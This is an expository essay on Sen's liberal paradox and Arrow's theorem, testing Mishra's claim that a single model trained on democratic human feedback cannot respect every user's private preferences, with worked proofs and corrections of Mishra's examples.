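# Does Sen's Liberal Paradox Show That One AI System Cannot Respect Every User's Private Preferences?

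## The claim and the ideas behind it

The liberal paradox is a theorem about collective decisions that Amartya Sen published in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). Roughly, Sen proved that no procedure can let even two people each decide one private matter, honour every unanimous preference, and still give an answer whatever people want. He imagined someone who wants pink walls when most of the community would like them white, and a majority "nosey enough" to mind whether a person sleeps on their back or their belly.

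Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied the theorem to the language models behind chatbots. He concluded that no model trained democratically on human feedback can respect the private preferences of all its users. "Democratically" here means that every user and everyone who gives feedback counts equally. For example, two students might use the same chatbot to study a novel full of racial slurs. One wants the chatbot to leave the slurs out of the passages it quotes to her, and the other wants every passage exactly as the novelist wrote it. Neither sees the other's screen, so each wish seems to concern only the student who has it. If Mishra is right, no democratic training method can guarantee both students what they want, and more data or a better algorithm would not help, because the obstacle is logical.

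Mishra advises developers to give up on a model that suits everybody and build models for particular groups and tasks. An online essay, *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, accepts the argument from Sen and goes further by proposing AIs tailored to each individual. Whether the theorem applies therefore matters in practice.

### How human feedback shapes a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of adjusting a language model after it has learned to predict text. First, annotators (Mishra calls them "reinforcers") compare two or more outputs for the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives any output a single score. In the standard formula, given in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), the probability that an annotator prefers output y to output z for prompt x is σ(r(x,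 y) − r(x, z)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns a gap between scores into a probability. Last, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy, meaning the model's tendency to produce one output or another, so that high-scoring outputs become more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the starting point. Fitting the scores merges the annotators' disagreements, because r depends on the prompt and the output but not on who is judging. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the passage without slurs and 30% prefer it with them. With only those two outputs to compare, the best-fitting scores differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and the minority's only effect is to make that gap somewhat smaller. Some developers merge disagreements even earlier, by taking a majority vote among the annotators who judged the same output, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes.

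RLHF is no longer the only method used at this stage of training. Liu and colleagues also cover methods in which another AI model supplies the comparisons, and methods for mathematics and coding in which a program checks the answer, so there are no preferences to combine. Other techniques, such as direct preference optimisation, don't use a separate reward model but still learn from human comparisons, and Coyne treats them as raising nearly all the same questions.

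Combining annotators' ratings into one score does no harm when they disagree because one of them misread the prompt. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews research on the possibility that people who understand the task may disagree because they hold different values. In that case, combining their ratings settles a conflict between them, whether or not anyone designed the procedure to do so.

### The vocabulary of social choice

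Social choice theory studies such procedures. List (2013), in *Social choice theory*, describes it as a cluster of models and results about turning individual inputs, such as votes or preferences, into collective outputs. The choice of procedure can matter as much as the votes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting methods each pick a different winner from the same ballots.

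Sen's example of wall colours illustrates the few terms needed to state his theorem. Ann and Bob are neighbours, and each will have either pink or white walls.

- A *social state* is a full description of an outcome, including what each person gets. "Ann pink, Bob white" is one of four, if everything else in the world stays fixed.
- A *preference profile* is one ranking of the social states for each person: here, Ann's ranking of the four states together with Bob's.
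- A *social choice rule* is a procedure that takes a preference profile and returns the acceptable social states. "Always return the state that Ann ranks first" is such a rule, though not one that Bob would vote for.
- A rule has *unrestricted domain* if it gives an answer for every possible preference profile, even one in which Ann cares more about Bob's walls than about her own.
- The *Pareto condition* is that if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the rule does not choose y when x is available. If Ann and Bob would both rather have two pink houses than two white ones, the rule may not return two white ones.
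- A person is *decisive* over two states if the rule never chooses the one they rank lower when the other is available. If Ann is decisive over "Ann pink, Bob white" and "both white", and she prefers the first, the rule may not return "both white", whatever Bob thinks.

Sen's condition on rights, *minimal liberalism*, is that at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of states. This condition is weak. A society would satisfy it by letting Ann choose the colour of her walls and Bob the colour of his, even if the majority decided everything else in their lives. Geist (2009) makes the same observation in lecture slides also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*. The weakness of the condition makes the theorem stronger, because if even this much liberty conflicts with the other requirements, more liberty will too.

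The Pareto condition and decisiveness have almost the same form. C(ρ) is the set of states that the rule returns for profile ρ, and x ≻ᵢ y means that person i strictly prefers x to y. When x and y are both available, the Pareto condition excludes y from C(ρ) if x ≻ᵢ y for every person i, while decisiveness excludes y if x ≻ᵢ y for one particular person, whatever the others prefer. A right in Sen's sense is therefore a kind of veto, which removes a state from C(ρ) but does not by itself put another state there.

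A *self-regarding preference* depends only on what the person gets, as when Ann wants pink walls and doesn't care about Bob's. A *nosy preference* is about what other people get or do in their own sphere, such as Bob's wish that Ann's walls were white. Nosy preferences in this technical sense can be reasonable. *Aggregation*, a chapter in an online Stanford textbook, gives the example of wanting other people not to see instructions for building a bomb. A rule with unrestricted domain must handle both kinds of preference.

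### The argument in four steps

With these terms in hand, Mishra's argument comes to this:

1. Training a model on many people's feedback is a social choice. The annotators' rankings go in, and the model's behaviour comes out.
2. Users' private preferences about that behaviour are rights in Sen's sense, so respecting a user's private preferences means making that user decisive over at least one pair of outcomes.
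3. By Sen's theorem, no social choice rule that has unrestricted domain and meets the Pareto condition can make two or more people decisive.
4. So no single model with democratic training respects everyone's private preferences.

Anyone who wants to resist the conclusion has to question one of the first three steps, and there are openings in each.

Step 1 has considerable technical support. Conitzer and colleagues hold that fitting one reward model to comparisons from diverse people amounts to preference aggregation, of a "rather intransparent or flawed" kind. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), citing Mishra, likewise treats the result of pooling annotators' labels as "an implicit aggregation rule". *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with the result that the best-fitting reward model ranks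 outputs in the same order as the Borda count, a voting method in which an option earns a point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. *Aggregation* presents a parallel result for direct preference optimisation, but warns that it may not hold exactly in deployed systems, for instance because developers may show annotators some types of output more often than others. Where it does hold, training closely resembles a vote in which no question is reserved for any one person, because the Borda count treats all voters alike on every question.

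Whether annotators are voters is less clear. Coyne distinguishes three roles for them. They can extend the designers' own judgments to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or hold authority as a sort of "mini-legislature" representing the public. They resemble an electorate only in the last role. The annotators for InstructGPT, an influential 2022 OpenAI model, fit the first. Its developers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and when selecting annotators they counted it against candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Mishra acknowledges that OpenAI selected for agreement with its researchers. He asks what would follow if annotators did represent the users, so step 1 is more a supposition about how training might work than a report of how it has worked.

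Step 1 also raises a formal worry. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) cites economist Kenneth Arrow's older impossibility theorem but acknowledges that its formal conditions do not transfer directly to RLHF. Arrow's theorem is about rankings of separate options, while RLHF optimises continuous scores using probabilities. Sen's theorem is also about rankings, so it may not transfer directly either. It is also unsettled what the options are. Conitzer and colleagues consider single responses, probability distributions over responses, and every possible setting of the model's parameters (which they reject as unmanageable). Only some of these seem to fully describe what each person gets.

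Step 2 extends the idea of a private matter from walls to text. Mishra's example is a user's own definition of harmlessness, such as the expectation that a model will avoid certain stereotypes about gender or race. But an output that goes to every user does not belong to any one of them the way Ann's walls belong to her. If each student can instead tell the chatbot how she wants her quotations, the outcome consists of two passages, one on each screen, and each student has something of her own to decide. Another, older difficulty, which Geist notes, is whether any matter is purely personal. People have disputed that label for smoking marijuana and for pornography, and they could dispute it for what a chatbot tells someone in private.

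The proof behind step 3 is short, and the doubts are about its conditions. The conclusion in step 4 mentions neither unrestricted domain nor the Pareto condition, so a developer willing to give up one of them could in principle protect both students. Geist discusses several ways to do this. One is to restrict the profiles that the rule must handle, which he finds possible but hard to motivate. Another is to disregard excessively nosy preferences, but this casts doubt on the whole idea of a rule that works from rankings alone. He also cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's 1974 proposal to let people decline to use their rights when using them would leave them worse off. The theorem also shows only that any rule meeting the other conditions must fail for at least one preference profile, and the users of an actual chatbot may not have such a profile.

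*Abilash Mishra on AI & Social Choice theory* (2024), a hostile blog post, makes a different sort of objection, based on how democracies work, in three versions. First, citizens delegate many decisions to experts or a cabinet, and would not want a representative committee to perform brain surgery on them. Second, they elect members of parliament, who can strike deals with one another, whereas a voting rule only adds up rankings. Third, ballots cover only certain questions, and nobody votes on the colour of a stranger's underwear in a distant city. Conitzer and colleagues, who are not replying to Mishra, take the first two ideas seriously as ways of collecting feedback. The people an AI system affects could elect representatives to judge its outputs, or could delegate their feedback rights to someone else, who might delegate them again.

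## Sen's theorem step by step

The theorem behind step 3 is sound whether or not these objections succeed. No social choice rule satisfies unrestricted domain, the Pareto condition and minimal liberalism together. Endriss (2019), in *Impossibility Theorems*, adds that this holds regardless of the number of states and for any group with at least two members.

The Pareto condition and the rights can only remove states, so we can prove the theorem by finding one preference profile in which together they remove every state, leaving the rule nothing to return.

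In Sen's own version, rules return a social preference relation, which records for any two states whether society prefers one of them. He required only that every finite set of states contain a best one. A circle, in which society prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, breaks this requirement. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) sums up the theorem as a clash between minimal liberalism, weak Pareto (the economists' name for the Pareto condition in this form) and acyclicity (the absence of such circles). Dougherty and Edward (2022), in *The effect of unconditional preferences on Sen's paradox*, use "a best element" instead of acyclicity. Endriss's version is simpler because it leaves out the social preference relation and asks directly which states cannot win.

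Sen's theorem applies even to rules that only have to find a best state. This is a weaker requirement than the one in Arrow's theorem, which concerns rules that must rank all the states consistently from top to bottom. A rule that only has to find a best state can satisfy Arrow's other conditions. *Arrow's General Possibility Theorem* (Gammie, 2026) gives an example for a finite number of states. Society prefers x to y if nobody ranks y above x and at least one person ranks x above y; otherwise it treats the two as equally good. This rule respects unanimity, has no dictator, and compares two states only by how people rank those two.

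### Prude, Lewd and the book

Sen's paper takes up only six pages of the *Journal of Political Economy*, and the best-known thing in it is a story about a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel. Two men might read it. Later writers usually call them Prude and Lewd. There are three social states:

- a: Prude reads the book.
- b: Lewd reads the book.
- c: Nobody reads it.

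The textbook chapter *Aggregation* writes out the two rankings:

- Prude: c ≻ a ≻ b
- Lewd: a ≻ b ≻ c

Prude thinks the book is indecent and would prefer that nobody read it. If somebody must, he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read the book, but he would prefer that Prude be made to read it.

States a and c differ only in whether Prude reads, so a liberal society makes Prude decisive over that pair. States b and c differ only in whether Lewd reads, so it makes Lewd decisive over them. Now each state runs into an objection:

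| State | What removes it |
|---|---|
| a: Prude reads | Prude's right, because he ranks c above a |
| c: nobody reads | Lewd's right, because he ranks b above c |
| b: Lewd reads | The Pareto condition, because both men rank a above b |

All three states are eliminated, so a rule that honours both rights and the Pareto condition cannot select any state for this profile, although unrestricted domain requires it to select one. The eliminations form a cycle. Unanimity ranks "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads", Prude's right ranks "nobody reads" above "Prude reads", and Lewd's right ranks "Lewd reads" above "nobody reads".

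The Pareto condition rules out b because both men prefer a, even though Prude's own right has already ruled out a. Like a right, the condition depends on which states are available, not on which ones the rule may choose, and a is available because Prude could read the book. If ruling out b this way seems unfair, that is a reason to doubt the Pareto condition, but it is not a gap in the proof.

Geist uses this example to describe a loophole that exists if the conditions apply only to choices between two states. A rule could pick c from a and c, b from b and c, and a from a and b, which would satisfy both rights and the Pareto condition in every two-way choice. The rule could still pick a from all three states, and Prude would have to read the book. Geist calls this "cheating", and it does make the right empty, since Prude could refuse the book only when "Lewd reads" was not an option. If a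 right also removes a state from the full set of options, the rule again has nothing it can choose in this example.

The example needs even less liberty than minimal liberalism grants. Prude uses only his right to refuse the book, and Lewd uses only his right to read it. The result would be the same if Prude had no right to insist on reading it. Geist's slides state this stronger form of the theorem, in which rights work in only one direction, under the name "super-minimal liberalism".

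### The proof

The story shows that one assignment of rights leads to a problem, but a proof has to cover every possible assignment. In the general case, two people, Ann and Bob, each have a right over one pair of states. The two pairs may be identical, share one state or have no states in common.

Suppose first that Ann and Bob are decisive over the same pair, x and y. Let Ann rank x above y and Bob rank y above x. Ann's right rules out y, and Bob's rules out x. If there are other states, let everyone rank them below both x and y, so that the Pareto condition rules them out too. No state is left to choose, so Ann and Bob cannot both have this right, just as two neighbours cannot both have the final say on the colour of the same fence.

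If the two pairs share one state, the book example proves this case. Call the shared state c, and let Ann be decisive over a and c and Bob over b and c. Give Ann Prude's ranking and Bob Lewd's. Everyone else, however many there are, ranks a above b, and everyone, including Ann and Bob, ranks a, b and c above all the remaining states. Ann's right then removes a, Bob's removes c, and unanimity removes b and all the remaining states, so there is no state left to choose.

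Rights over one's own walls are of this kind when there are only two colours. Ann's pair keeps the colour of Bob's walls fixed and Bob's pair keeps the colour of Ann's fixed, so the two pairs always have exactly one state in common. Say that it is "both white". The paradox arises if Ann detests pink but would sooner live behind pink walls herself than see Bob enjoy his, while Bob would like pink walls and would like even better to see Ann stuck with them. (Both of them rank two pink houses last.)

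That leaves pairs with no state in common. Let Ann be decisive over x and y, and Bob over z and w. The profile is:

- Ann: w ≻ x ≻ y ≻ z
- Bob: y ≻ z ≻ w ≻ x
- Everyone else: w above x, and y above z, in any ranking that fits
- Everyone, including Ann and Bob: these four states above all others

Ann ranks x above y, so her right removes y. Bob ranks z above w, so his right removes w. Everyone ranks w above x and y above z, so the Pareto condition removes x and z. The Pareto condition also removes every state outside these four, because everyone prefers x to each of them. Without this last step, which Endriss's proof includes explicitly, the rule could still return a fifth state.

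The rankings look artificial as strings of letters, but a third colour is enough to produce them. Suppose Ann may choose between pink and white for her own walls when Bob's are white, and Bob may choose between pink and white for his when Ann's are green. The four states are then:

- x: Ann pink, Bob white
- y: both white
- z: Ann green, Bob pink
- w: Ann green, Bob white

Ann cares most that Bob's walls are white. For her own walls, she prefers green, then pink, then white. Bob likes two white houses best. He can tolerate green walls on Ann's house, preferably if his own are pink, but he can't bear pink walls on hers. These tastes give the two rankings in the proof. The two remaining states, in which Bob's walls are pink and Ann's are pink or white, are also ruled out because both neighbours prefer two white houses, so no state is left to choose. This can happen without either neighbour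 being mad, as long as each cares about the other's walls.

These cases cover every possibility, so the theorem holds. Gammie has checked it with Isabelle, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. The formal version has seven cases because it tracks which state comes first in each pair, but they reduce to the same three kinds of overlap. Gammie finds little insight in the details except that, once two people are decisive, the Pareto condition can complete a Condorcet cycle. A Condorcet cycle is the older voting paradox in which one majority prefers x to y, another prefers y to z, and a third prefers z to x.

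The comparison also explains why the theorem needs two people with rights. If only Ann had rights, she would agree with every link, because each would come either from her own right or from a preference everyone shares. One person's ranking cannot run in a circle, so the links could not form one.

### Rights against unanimity

Sen's theorem does not rule out respecting both people's private choices. A right over one pair of states removes at most one state, the one its holder ranks lower, so two such rights remove at most two. Two different pairs contain at least three states between them, so at least one state survives whatever anybody's preferences are. A rule that returns every surviving state therefore has unrestricted domain and satisfies minimal liberalism. In the book example it returns b, in which Lewd reads the book and Prude does not. The only problem with this result is that both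 men prefer a.

The same count works for larger groups. Twenty neighbours who each choose between two colours face 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, social states. If each neighbour is decisive over one pair, their rights remove at most twenty states. A person's right over their own walls would naturally cover many more pairs, one for each combination of colours on the other nineteen houses. With rights that broad, counting no longer shows that any state must remain, and Gibbard found a case in which such rights clash with each other even without the Pareto condition. Minimal liberalism doesn't require such broad rights.

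The Pareto condition also cannot conflict with the rights of just one person. Suppose only Ann has a right, whether over one pair of states or a hundred. Neither her right nor the Pareto condition can rule out the state she ranks first. Her right rules out a state only when she prefers another, and the Pareto condition does so only when everyone, including Ann, prefers another. A rule that returns every state not ruled out will therefore always have at least one to return. For example, the rule "always return the state that Ann ranks first" satisfies the Pareto condition and makes Ann decisive over every pair. According to Gammie, this is why the theorem requires two decisive people, since requiring only one would allow dictatorships.

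And if nobody has rights, the Pareto condition and unrestricted domain are easy to satisfy together. The Borda count, the points system that resembles the fitting of a reward model, does so. Applied to the book, it goes as follows:

| State | Points from Prude | Points from Lewd | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: Prude reads | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| b: Lewd reads | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c: nobody reads | 2 | 0 | 2 |

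"Prude reads" wins the vote, so the book goes to the one man who would rather not read it. This result is efficient, since no other state is better for both men, but it overrides Prude's right to refuse.

The conflict is therefore between individual rights and unanimity. Sen's abstract begins with the familiar complaint that majority voting lets a majority interfere in matters that should be none of its business. Letting the group overrule individuals only when everyone agrees does not solve this problem. The Pareto principle, which gives people what all of them prefer, is hard to object to, and Geist calls it a "sacred cow" of the literature on social welfare. But Sen concluded that "in a very basic sense liberal values conflict with the Pareto principle". Somebody who takes the principle seriously, as he thought economists did, has trouble consistently holding even very mild liberal values.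 Economists had thought of the principle as an expression of individual liberty, but Sen replied that its consequences can be "deeply illiberal" when there are more than two alternatives.

The conflict can arise only when there are more than two alternatives. If there are only two states and one person has a right over them, unanimity cannot overrule that person, because a unanimous preference must include theirs. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", and neither has a right over that pair, so their shared preference creates a conflict only in combination with the two men's rights over other pairs.

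Gammie notes that Sen's treatment of liberalism has attracted much criticism. Other writers have drawn a different moral from the theorem, preferring to redefine rights or to discount some preferences. But as the count above shows, when each person has rights over one distinct pair, those rights never conflict among themselves. The contradiction must therefore come from adding the Pareto condition, or from preferences that make that condition apply.

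### How often the conditions conflict

For any rule that gives two people rights and produces an answer at every profile, the theorem guarantees that there is some profile at which the rule violates either one of those rights or the Pareto condition. In symbols, with F for a rule and ρ for a profile, the theorem has the form ∀F ∃ρ. It does not show that every such rule fails at every profile, which would have the form ∀F ∀ρ.

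A small change to the book example shows the difference. If we replace Lewd with a man who wants to read the book himself but would rather no one read it than make Prude read it, his ranking is b ≻ c ≻ a. Prude's ranking stays the same. The two rights still remove a and c, but the new man doesn't prefer a to b, so unanimity doesn't remove b. He reads the book, Prude doesn't, and all the conditions hold for this profile.

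Once it is settled who has which rights, every rule that grants them fails on the same profile, so a cleverer rule does not help. The proof does not show how often such profiles occur. *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) points out that many impossibility theorems in social choice likewise rest on worst-case analysis, in which the proof constructs one problematic profile. It describes two common responses: restricting the profiles that a rule must handle, and working out how likely the problematic ones are. Critics have found the assumptions behind both unrealistic. The paper also suggests that the relevance of worst cases becomes questionable if AI allows people to make collective decisions more often and on a larger scale.

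In the book example, the profiles that cause trouble can be counted by hand. If neither man is indifferent between any two states, each has six possible rankings, which makes 36 profiles. Rights and unanimity together rule out all three states in only two of them. One is Sen's. In the other, Prude and Lewd swap characters, so Prude's ranking is b ≻ a ≻ c and Lewd's is c ≻ b ≻ a. If all 36 profiles were equally likely, a rule could satisfy every condition about 94% of the time. Failure is rarer with bystanders, who have no rights but count towards unanimity. Each bystander halves the chance of failure if all six of their possible rankings are equally likely, so with eight bystanders it falls to 1 in 4,608.

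In *The Probability of Sen's Liberal Paradox*, Dougherty and Edward asked how often acyclicity, weak Pareto and minimal liberalism conflict when there are few restrictions on preferences. Their preliminary computations found that the properties often conflict, and suggested that conflict becomes more likely as the number of voters or alternatives increases.

The two results need not contradict each other. In the book example, only two people have rights, no matter how large the group is. If newcomers also had rights, there would be more ways for conflicts to arise, and they could become more frequent as the group grew. Acyclicity is also a stricter requirement than having an option left to choose, since a cycle among three unpopular states violates it even when everyone is content with a fourth. Both calculations also depend on an assumption about how likely each preference profile is. Real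 people do not pick their rankings at random, and we cannot tell from the theorem how often, if ever, their preferences produce the paradox.

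## How the theorem was applied to models trained on human feedback

Mishra's October 2023 paper applies Sen's theorem to language models mostly by relabelling its terms. A model's possible outputs replace social states, annotators replace the people, and the training procedure replaces the social choice rule. Annotators also have rights, as people do in Sen's theorem. An annotator has a right over two outputs if the outputs differ only in features private to that annotator, so that nobody else should have a say in choosing between them.

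Using these labels, Mishra infers from Sen's theorem, without a new proof, that democratic RLHF cannot let more than one annotator build private ethical preferences into the model, and that universal alignment through RLHF is therefore impossible. He urges developers to pursue "narrow" alignment with particular groups and recommends that regulators make developers disclose their voting rules.

He mistakenly treats two of the theorem's requirements as one. He writes that it requires only "the existence of a best alternative (the Pareto axiom)", but always having something to return is a separate requirement from respecting unanimity. Combining them hides one of the conditions that a developer could give up.

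Mishra's paper has had little close scrutiny. Conitzer and colleagues mention it in a footnote as an application of Arrow's theorem. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, cite it as a direct application of social choice conditions to RLHF, then examine how far such results carry over. A marker's comment on a student's coursework, *Aligning Artificial Intelligence with Human Values*, describes the paper as still a preprint. The closest thing to a reply is a hostile blog post, *Abilash Mishra on AI & Social Choice theory*, which goes through the paper almost line by line.

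### The example of party X

Mishra illustrates Sen's theorem with two annotators, A and B, and three outputs about a political party called X:

- Output 1: X is fascist.
- Output 2: X is not fascist.
- Output 3: X has a complicated agenda that fits neither description.

A strongly opposes X but would rather stay neutral than reveal that opinion, so A's ranking is 3 ≻ 1 ≻ 2, where 3 is the neutral output. B doesn't mind revealing a political opinion and would rather assert output 2 than stay neutral. Mishra gives B's ranking as 2 ≻ 3 ≻ 1.

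The example closely follows the story of Prude and Lewd, with the neutral output in place of "nobody reads the book". If we carry over the rights from that story, A is decisive over outputs 1 and 3, and B over outputs 2 and 3. A's right then removes output 1, and B's right removes output 3. Both annotators rank 3 above 1 and disagree about the other two pairs, so the Pareto condition removes only output 1, which A's right has already removed. There is no paradox, although A will dislike the result, because output 2 remains, it respects both rights, and there is no output that both annotators prefer to it.

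(Mishra writes that B's preference should settle the choice between 1 and 3, although the reason he gives concerns A. Since both rank 3 above 1, it makes no difference here.)

The mistake is in B's ranking. To match Lewd's, it should be 1 ≻ 2 ≻ 3, which makes B someone who shares A's view of the party but can't stand fence-sitting. Sen's cycle then returns:

| Output | What removes it |
|---|---|
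| 1: X is fascist | A's right, because A ranks 3 above 1 |
| 2: X is not fascist | The Pareto condition, because both rank 1 above 2 |
| 3: X is complicated | B's right, because B ranks 2 above 3 |

Mishra's original rankings could also produce a cycle if the rights were different. Suppose A were decisive over outputs 1 and 2, while B kept the right over 2 and 3. A's right would rule out 2, B's would rule out 3, and unanimity would rule out 1. But A would then decide whether the model calls X fascist or denies it, which is much harder to defend as a private matter than A's wish to stay neutral. The flaw in Mishra's example does not affect Sen's theorem.

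*Abilash Mishra on AI & Social Choice theory* quotes these rankings without pointing out the error. It objects that whether a party is fascist is a question of fact, so a model should draw on a reliable database instead of annotators' preferences. This argument is too quick, because people dispute what "fascist" means. Still, it points to something odd about the example, which treats a public claim about a political party as a matter over which one annotator has a personal right.

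### Whether a shared output can be private

By Mishra's definition, A has a right over outputs 1 and 3 only if they differ only in features private to A. But they differ in what every user who asks about X will read. Mishra treats whether A reveals a political opinion as private, but users who read the output don't learn how A rated it. A's opinion could be revealed only when A submits the rating. Whichever output the model gives, the developer can protect A by keeping ratings confidential, as in a secret ballot.

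The same problem affects almost any pair of shared outputs, with a few possible exceptions. Two outputs might differ only in whether they disclose Ann's medical history. Many of us would agree that nobody else should have a say in that choice, which meets one half of Mishra's definition. The other half requires the difference to be confined to Ann, and it fails because everybody would read a different text. Another exception is the answer to a prompt that only one person will ever type, perhaps because it contains the draft of her novel. That answer meets both halves, but only because nobody else receives it. Mishra's main example of a private preference, a user's own definition of harmlessness, fits neither case if the model applies one definition to everybody.

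Sen's proof still holds, because it works for any two pairs of states, private or not. But the reason for wanting minimal liberalism is weaker when the states aren't private. If A and B each demand the right to decide a sentence that a million people will read, a rule that denies one of them that right settles a disagreement about something they share, as voting rules usually do, without invading anyone's personal sphere.

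### From some profile to every user

Mishra concludes that any model trained by democratic norms will violate every user's private ethical preferences. Even if annotators have rights over outputs, Sen's theorem is too weak to support this conclusion. It shows only that each rule fails for at least one combination of individual preferences.

A trained model is a rule's output for one profile of preferences. A rule that would fail if the annotators were Prude and Lewd may therefore produce an acceptable model for the annotators a developer hired. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly argues that, in machine learning generally, results that hold universally can be too pessimistic because they rule out mechanisms that work well on realistic data. It adds that they can also be too optimistic, since a mechanism may fail badly when the data change or people start to behave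 strategically. So if a developer's annotators show no sign of Sen's cycle, that is weaker evidence about future users than about those annotators.

Even when a profile makes the conditions conflict, the rule does not have to violate every annotator's right. In the corrected version of the party example, whose profile was chosen to produce such a conflict, output 1 violates only A's right and output 3 violates only B's. Output 2 violates neither right, though both annotators would have preferred output 1. So whichever output the rule returns, it violates a protected preference of at most one annotator.

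Part of the trouble may be an ambiguous phrase. Mishra writes that democratic RLHF cannot let more than one annotator encode private preferences "irrespective of the ethical preferences of other reinforcers". This could mean that no rule can guarantee two annotators that their private preferences will prevail whatever the others want, which is true if the rule must also have unrestricted domain and satisfy the Pareto condition. It could also mean that, whatever the others want, at most one annotator's private preferences will prevail. That is false, because two annotators who agree about everything can both get their way. The conclusion that one AI system cannot respect every user's private preferences depends on something like the second reading.

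In *Mission Impossible*, Habib, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reach a conclusion about everyone by making assumptions about what people actually want. They suppose that each cultural group finds some of a model's possible actions acceptable and the rest unacceptable. A policy fails a group if it has any chance of taking an action that the group finds unacceptable. They also assume "Strict Intolerance", which means that each of N groups accepts exactly one action and no two groups accept the same one. If a policy chooses among these N actions with equal probability, each group finds its behaviour unacceptable with probability (N − 1)/N, so the policy fails every group.

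In a softer version, each group gives its own favourite action a value of 1 and the other groups' favourites a small value s. A group is satisfied if the average value of the policy's actions reaches a threshold t. When t is greater than s, an even split satisfies no group once N exceeds (1 − s)/(t − s). With s = 0.1 and t = 0.5, for example, this happens with three or more groups.

These results depend on the even split as well as on intolerance. Under Strict Intolerance, a policy that always took the first group's favourite action would satisfy that group and score just as well on total acceptance across all groups. Habib and colleagues also claim that no single policy can satisfy all groups if some action divides two of them. That doesn't follow from their stated assumptions, because both groups may accept another action. But they do specify the kind of disagreement that would make a model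 fail everyone. Mishra offers no evidence that annotators or users disagree in the way his conclusion requires.

### Arrow's theorem and the "unique" voting rule

Mishra's paper has a second argument, based on Arrow's theorem. Arrow studied rules that turn a preference profile into a social ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions for such a rule:

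- It has unrestricted domain.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone strictly prefers x to y, it ranks x above y.
- It has no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the social ranking always follows.
- Its ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank x and y. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are more than two alternatives. Conitzer and colleagues note that a similar theorem covers rules that pick only a winner or a set of acceptable options, so developers can't avoid the problem just by using a rule that doesn't rank every option.

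Arrow's theorem shows that no voting rule meets all of its conditions. Mishra takes it to imply that there is no unique voting rule for training a model democratically, which is a different claim, since it would also be true if two rules met all the conditions and a developer could use either. Relaxing a condition makes many rules available, and the problem is then how to choose among them. According to Conitzer and colleagues, the usual lesson is to relax independence, because otherwise the result is a dictatorship, an oligarchy or a veto for some person or small group. Relaxing independence allows rules such as the Borda count. As *Aggregation* explains, the Borda count meets a milder form of independence, in which the choice between two options may also depend on how many others each voter places between them.

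Mishra does have an example of rules that disagree. It divides annotators into three groups:

| Share of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | σ₁ | σ₂ | σ₃ |
| 45% | σ₂ | σ₃ | σ₁ |
| 25% | σ₃ | σ₁ | σ₂ |

Under plurality voting, which counts only first choices, σ₂ wins with 45%. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, σ₃, and transfers its 25% to σ₁, which then wins by 55% to 45%. Mishra's text swaps these two winners. In pairwise votes, σ₁ beats σ₂ by 55 to 45, σ₂ beats σ₃ by 75 to 25, and σ₃ beats σ₁ by 70 to 30, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The Borda count gives σ₂ 120 points per hundred annotators, σ₃ 95 and σ₁ 85, which puts the runoff winner last.

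The reversal does not undermine Mishra's point that the choice of rule matters. The same table also shows that plurality violates independence, because the winner can switch from σ₂ to σ₁ when some people reconsider σ₃. If the third group moves σ₁ above σ₃ and everyone still ranks σ₁ and σ₂ in the same order, σ₁ wins with 55% of first choices.

None of this makes equal treatment impossible, although *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) claims that Arrow's theorem can be used to prove that no AI system treats all its users and human supervisors equally. Plurality, instant runoff and the Borda count all treat voters equally, in the sense that two people could swap ballots without affecting the result, but they violate independence. Pairwise majority voting treats voters equally and satisfies independence, but it can produce cycles.

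Mishra also calls Sen's theorem stronger than Arrow's because it uses fewer conditions, but neither theorem contains the other. Sen's theorem drops independence and the requirement of a full ranking. It also replaces the ban on dictators with minimal liberalism, which demands more, because nobody can be a dictator if two people each decide at least one matter.

### How training differs from an election

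Both theorems assume that everybody ranks the same options. Dai and Fleisig point out that RLHF is very different. They treat each option as a prompt together with a response, so the number of possible options is unlimited. Each annotator compares a small sample, different annotators see different samples, and the annotators may not be typical of the population. The aim also differs, because an election picks a winner from a list of candidates, while a reward model must score responses that nobody has rated.

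Dai and Fleisig don't discuss Sen's theorem, but we can work out which of these differences affect it. The number of options doesn't affect it, since the theorem holds however many there are.

Replacing winners with scores makes little difference either. Let r be the reward model's score, and suppose a right over two outputs means their scores must follow the right-holder's ranking. In the corrected party example, A's right requires r(3) > r(1), B's right requires r(2) > r(3), and unanimity requires r(1) > r(2). Together these give r(1) > r(2) > r(3) > r(1), which is impossible because no number is greater than itself. This answers much of the worry that a theorem about rankings might not apply to a method based on scores. The argument does need a weaker definition of a right, because the penalty that keeps a model near its starting point leaves even low-scoring outputs some chance of appearing.

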